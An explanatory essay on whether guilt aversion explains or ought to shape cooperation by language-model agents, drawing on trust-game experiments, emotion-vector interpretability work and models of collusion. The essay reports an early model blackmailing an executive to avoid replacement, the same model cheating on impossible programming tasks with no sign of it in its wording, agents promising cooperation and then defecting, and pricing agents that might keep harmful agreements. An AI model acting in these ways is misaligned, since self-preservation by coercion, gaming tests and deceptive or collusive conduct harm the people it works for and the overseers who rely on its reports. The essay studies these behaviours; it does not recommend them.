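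Requiring a large sacrifice with each apology also hurts sincere agents, which makes guilt less likely to evolve. Rosenstock and O'Connor found that the sacrifice can be smaller if expressions of guilt are at least somewhat trustworthy. Language models' apologies are harder to trust, because a model can write a moving one without giving anything up, whatever it does next. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment, pairs of Mistral agents apologised to each other and then both defected, so each agent would have had good reason to demand compensation as well as an apology.

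O'Connor points out that evolution acts on psychological traits only through their effects on behaviour. An agent with a simple rule to apologise, pay compensation and cooperate would spread just as well as one with a guilt term that led it to do the same things.

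## Where does the comparison with human guilt break down?

An agent could follow the guilt formula without having anything like a human conscience. Some differences between such an agent and a person who feels guilt weaken guilt aversion as an explanation of how existing models behave, and others are reasons not to build guilt aversion into new models.

### Feelings

Human guilt is unpleasant, and people act partly to avoid feeling it. Simple guilt only requires a player to choose as if they lost θ dollars for each dollar of the other player's shortfall. A language model could do that without feeling anything, so guilt aversion could still describe its choices.

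Someone who dislikes letting down a stranger in a laboratory probably also dislikes letting down a friend, because both cause guilt. In Bracht and Regner's experiment, people who expected to feel bad about everyday mishaps also cooperated more in the trust game. If nothing similar connects a language model's choices in different situations, a θ estimated in one game may be a poor predictor of the model's behavior in another.

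Researchers have begun to look for such a connection inside models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. The "guilty" vector makes words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely. The vectors also activated when a message only implied an emotion, as in one from a user who had been at a party instead of calling their mother on her birthday.

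Some of these vectors have large effects on behaviour. In a simulated company, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of trials without steering, in 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, and in none when they strengthened the "calm" one. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote. A model's wording is therefore a poor guide to which emotion concepts are influencing it. Wording can also be a poor guide to behaviour, since the agents that Ufeoshi and colleagues tested often wrote about rebuilding cooperation and then defected.

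None of this shows that a representation of guilt makes a trustee share. Kumar and colleagues came closer to the games in this literature by steering Qwen3-32B along directions derived from text labelled by emotion. Stronger steering produced larger changes in how much the model sent in a trust game. But the model played the trustor, and a change in its optimism or general generosity would have had the same effect. Nobody appears to have strengthened a guilt vector in a trustee and varied what the trustor expected.

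The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that such vectors amount to emotions. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that an emotion reorganises how a person thinks and acts for as long as the situation lasts. Fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and guilt motivates people to repair damage they have caused. In their view, Claude has learned concepts of emotions, which affect its output in the same way as any other information in the conversation. They would accept lasting changes in how a model processes information as evidence of emotion, and do not object to its lack of a body or conscious feeling.

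Sofroniew and colleagues' results partly support this criticism. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, and they respond to a fictional character's emotions as well as to the assistant's. An active "guilty" vector may therefore mean only that someone in the text has reason to feel guilty. The model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it could retrieve the idea that it let a partner down. Without memory, though, it can't do this once the transcript is gone, while a person can still feel guilty at the next meeting.

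This counts against explaining a model's cooperation by a lasting feeling of guilt, but not against using a formula that describes the model as if it felt guilt. It is also hardly an objection to designing agents with a guilt penalty, since Nguyen and colleagues' simulated hunters learned from one without having any emotions.

### What a model gives up

A trustee who shares in Charness and Dufwenberg's game gives up about $4 that he could have spent. A model playing the same game gives up four dollars that exist only in its prompt, and it may treat generosity as free. This is a problem for estimating guilt, because θ is a rate of exchange between a player's own payoff and the other player's shortfall. Suppose a model chooses according to:

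value = w × own points − g × partner's shortfall

A model's guilt sensitivity, θ, is g/w, where w is the weight it gives each point of its own payoff and g is the weight it gives each point of its partner's shortfall. If both weights are 1, θ is 1. If g is 0.1 and w is 0.01, θ is 10. The second model gives its partner's shortfall a tenth as much weight as the first does, yet it appears ten times as guilt-prone because it gives its own points only a hundredth as much.

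A researcher can check for this by also measuring how strongly the model responds to its own payoff when nobody else is affected. This check is imperfect, since a model may pick the larger of two numbers simply because it looks like the right answer.

Generosity is more clearly a sacrifice for the model when an experimenter tells it to maximise its points, because sharing then conflicts with its instructions. During training, an agent can give up reward. Once a company deploys an agent, a person usually bears the loss from its generosity. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make decisions for some of their participants and paid both people in each pair based on the result of one randomly chosen game. When ChatGPT was generous at its own side's expense, the person it represented earned less.

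Low stakes weaken guilt as an explanation because a choice in which a player gives up nothing is poor evidence of any motive. They are less of a problem for a designer, who can define the agent's payoff as whatever the agent is supposed to protect. In practice that will often be its user's money, and an agent that is generous with someone else's money is not making a sacrifice in the ordinary sense.

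### The user and the counterpart

In the economists' games, a person avoids guilt by giving up some of their own payoff. An agent acting for a user may instead please the person it is dealing with by giving up some of the user's payoff. Giving the agent a separate guilt sensitivity toward its user helps, but does not by itself produce a sensible compromise.

Suppose an agent is selling a bicycle for a user who expects to get $200, and the buyer expects to pay $150. At any price between these amounts, the two people's shortfalls add up to $50, so an agent equally sensitive to both has no preference among these prices. It sells for $150 if it is slightly more sensitive to the buyer, and holds out for $200 if it is slightly more sensitive to the user. Squaring each shortfall, as Attanasi and colleagues do, would lead an equally sensitive agent to settle on $175.

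People do seem to want such agents to consider both sides. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. For half of them, the dictator was a person, and for the rest it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating, which encouraged them to report what they thought others considered appropriate.

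Both groups rated an equal split most appropriate. But eight of the 11 divisions, including every one that favoured the dictator, received lower ratings when the dictator delegated the decision to the model. The gap was largest for a slightly selfish gift of £4, at about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. They found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that a model should be neither ungenerous nor so generous that it is unfair to the person it represents.

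The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is indirect. If a model offers £8 of the £10, rejecting the offer takes the remaining £2 from the user, which does not obviously protect them. Participants may instead have thought that an overly generous offer from a machine was a mistake, and that nobody had to take advantage of it. A more direct test would be to ask participants how appropriate the offer itself was.

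Conflicts between the user's expectations and the counterpart's are mainly an objection to the design, but they also complicate the explanation. A model that bargains hard may be acting to avoid disappointing its user, and an experimenter who states only the counterpart's expectation could mistake it for a selfish model.

### When people expect little of a machine

An agent that avoids disappointing people has little reason to cooperate with those who expect nothing from it. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, an agent with a guilt sensitivity (θ) of 0.8 shares if it thinks the trustor expects a 60% chance of sharing, but keeps the money if it thinks she expects a 40% chance. If people expect less of machines than of each other, the agent could treat them worse than an equally sensitive person would, which would lower their expectations further.

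Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest this could happen. In their main experiment, 2,905 participants played five games, and in most versions they knew whether ChatGPT or the other person would decide. The table shows how often participants made the trusting or cooperative choice.

| Game | When a person decided for the partner | When ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, as trustor | 74% | 62% |
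| Prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | 76% | 70% |

Trustees also returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them. A measure of how kind participants believed the other side to be fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Letting people personalise ChatGPT with seven questions about their character did not help. When participants did not know who was deciding, they cooperated about as much as they did with a person, even though they expected others to delegate the decision.

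People sometimes expect at least as much from machines as from other people. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in games played once. American trustors trusted an artificial agent 78% of the time and a person 74%, and the Japanese figures were 79% and 68%. The instructions described the agent as developed to care about outcomes much as people do, which may have encouraged trust. Dvorak and colleagues had each participant choose separately for a human and for ChatGPT, which may have prompted participants to treat the two differently.

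In a trust game, the trustor's decision to risk her money also suggests that she expects something back, which gives her some protection from an agent that would exploit low expectations. What people predict can differ from what they find acceptable. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants judged a model more harshly than a person for giving less than half, which is what a guilt-averse agent would do if it exploited low expectations.

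Agents can also change what people expect. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the experiment with fair, cooperative and selfish agents, reports that participants rated the fair agents as more trustworthy than human partners and reached agreements to cooperate with them more often. The fair agents gave weight to the common interest whatever their partner expected. A developer could combine guilt with a similar minimum standard, so that low expectations never justify bad treatment. Low expectations are therefore a serious objection to guilt as an agent's only motive, but not to guilt as an explanation of cooperation, because the theory predicts that a model will cooperate less when people expect less.

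### Do people feel guilty towards machines?

Two people can each feel guilty towards the other, but people may feel little guilt towards an agent. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) make this claim in *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. Karpus and colleagues found much stronger support for it in the United States than in Japan.

In the trust game, both players got 30 points if the trustor stopped. If she continued, the trustee could cooperate, giving each player 70, or take 100 and leave her with nothing. American trustees cooperated with 75% of the people who had trusted them but only 34% of the artificial agents. In Japan, the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

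Afterwards, participants who had exploited a cooperative partner in this game or in a prisoner's dilemma rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 when the partner was a person and 0.7 when it was an artificial agent. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 for an artificial agent and about the same for a person. The true difference among Americans may be larger, because people who would feel very guilty about exploiting a person tend to cooperate with people, so they are missing from the group that exploited a person. More of them probably exploited the artificial agent, yet the group that did so still reported less guilt.

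Karpus and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation between how people feel about exploiting an agent and how willing they are to do it. Participants also had an obvious reason not to feel guilty, since the artificial agent's points benefited nobody. In the simple guilt model, a trustee who would gain 30 points by defecting, and whose partner would lose 70, cooperates if θ is at least 0.43/τ. Participants might exploit a machine because they have a low θ toward machines, or because they believe it expects nothing, which makes τ zero. The experiment did not measure second-order beliefs, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

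The drop in trustworthiness was much smaller in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, where a real person bore the loss. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but Karpus and colleagues also cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its earnings went to someone. An agent could therefore reduce exploitation by truthfully telling people who will bear the loss.

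How guilty people feel towards machines matters for the design of a guilt-averse agent, although it does not directly explain why a model cooperates. The agent may often meet people who do not feel the same concern for it. If it keeps sharing because they expect it to, they can take advantage of this without feeling bad.

### Inflated expectations

A partner can also exploit a guilt-averse agent by exaggerating how much the partner expects to receive. A dictator with a θ above 1 gives a recipient whatever he thinks she expects. If she expects $3 but convinces him that she expects $8, she gains $5 by lying. She faces no penalty for the lie, and a program could repeat it to thousands of agents.

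One experiment tested whether people try to make others feel guilty in a related way, by controlling what others know about the harm their choices would cause. In this version of the trust game, the trustee could choose a kind outcome, which gave the trustor 10 and the trustee 4, or a selfish one, which gave the trustee 6 and the trustor either 6 or nothing. Four out of five trustors learned which amount the selfish outcome would give them, and could then tell the trustee or stay silent.

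To make the trustee feel as guilty as possible, a trustor should have revealed the amount when it was nothing and hidden it when it was 6. If the trustee thought she was certain he would be kind, a selfish choice would leave her 10 short of what she expected when the amount was nothing, but only 4 short when it was 6. He would therefore need a θ of 0.2 to be kind in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Silence could work because some trustors did not know the amount, so a silent trustor was not necessarily hiding it.

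Trustees were susceptible to this. They were most likely to be kind when they learned that the trustor would otherwise get nothing, and least likely when they learned that she would get 6. But trustors did not take full advantage of it, and some revealed the 6 even though silence would have served them better. (Altruism could also explain the trustees' choices, because kindness was worth more to the trustor when she would otherwise get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion could not, because it predicts the selfish choice in both cases.)

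People may not manipulate others because they dislike doing so or because it doesn't occur to them. A developer can't rely on similar restraint from a negotiating program that is trying to get the best price. People in dictator games also often give less once a recipient expects more than half, which gives them some protection against manipulation that an agent using only the simple guilt-aversion formula lacks.

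A developer could limit the expectations that count, for example to an equal share or to what the agent has promised. The agent could also discount claims from anyone who would benefit from them, although it would then sometimes disappoint people who were telling the truth. Exploitation is a strong objection to building simple guilt into an agent without limits. It is not evidence against guilt as an explanation, because a model that gave more to partners with exaggerated expectations could well be guilt averse.

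### Loyalty to the wrong people

Guilt can also support cooperation that harms others. *Emotions matter for policy-making* (Ferrario and Manzoni, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model of two firms that collude to keep prices high. Suppose each firm earns $1 million a year this way. If one slightly undercuts the other, it takes the whole market and earns $2 million that year, but competition then drives both firms' profits to zero.

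The firm that cheats leaves the other $1 million short of what it expected, so guilt lowers the value of cheating to $2 million minus θ × $1 million. How tempting it still is depends on the firm's discount factor, δ, which is the value it places on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. Colluding forever is worth $1 million/(1 − δ), so the firm keeps colluding if:

δ ≥ (1 − θ)/(2 − θ)

Ferrario and Manzoni also derive the condition for firms that choose how much to produce instead of what price to charge. The table shows the results of both formulas for several levels of guilt, including the average θ of 0.31 that Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval estimated for people in a different game.

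| Guilt sensitivity (θ) | Lowest δ for collusion when firms set prices | Lowest δ for collusion when firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

With a θ of 1 or more, the firms collude even if they care nothing about the future. Guilt has less effect once the cartel has broken down, because firms that expect tough competition are not disappointed by it.

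Guilt also makes the usual remedies less effective. Suppose the two firms set prices and δ is 0.6. Without guilt, a regulator can break up the cartel with an average fine of about $333,000 a year, including years when it doesn't catch them. If θ is 0.5, the average fine needed rises to about $667,000. Rewards for firms or employees who report the collusion also have to rise. These are theoretical results, but Ferrario and Manzoni note that Cooper and Kühn (2014) suggested guilt as one reason communication helped people collude in an experiment.

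Companies could run into the same problem with agents that set prices, bid in auctions or check each other's work. An agent that dislikes letting down its fellow agents may keep a harmful agreement or fail to report it. In the simulated market described earlier, GPT-4o charged more than self-interested sellers would, though nothing in that experiment suggests that guilt was the reason.

Adding guilt toward customers would help only if customers expected low prices. After years of collusion they may expect high ones, and then simple guilt gives the agent no reason to feel that it has let them down. A developer could have the agent compare its prices with what customers would pay under competition, but it would then be following a standard of fairness rather than avoiding guilt. This is a problem for designing agents around guilt, but it doesn't weaken guilt aversion as an explanation of how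 they cooperate. Human guilt can also protect a cartel, so the danger here is that an agent would be too much like people.
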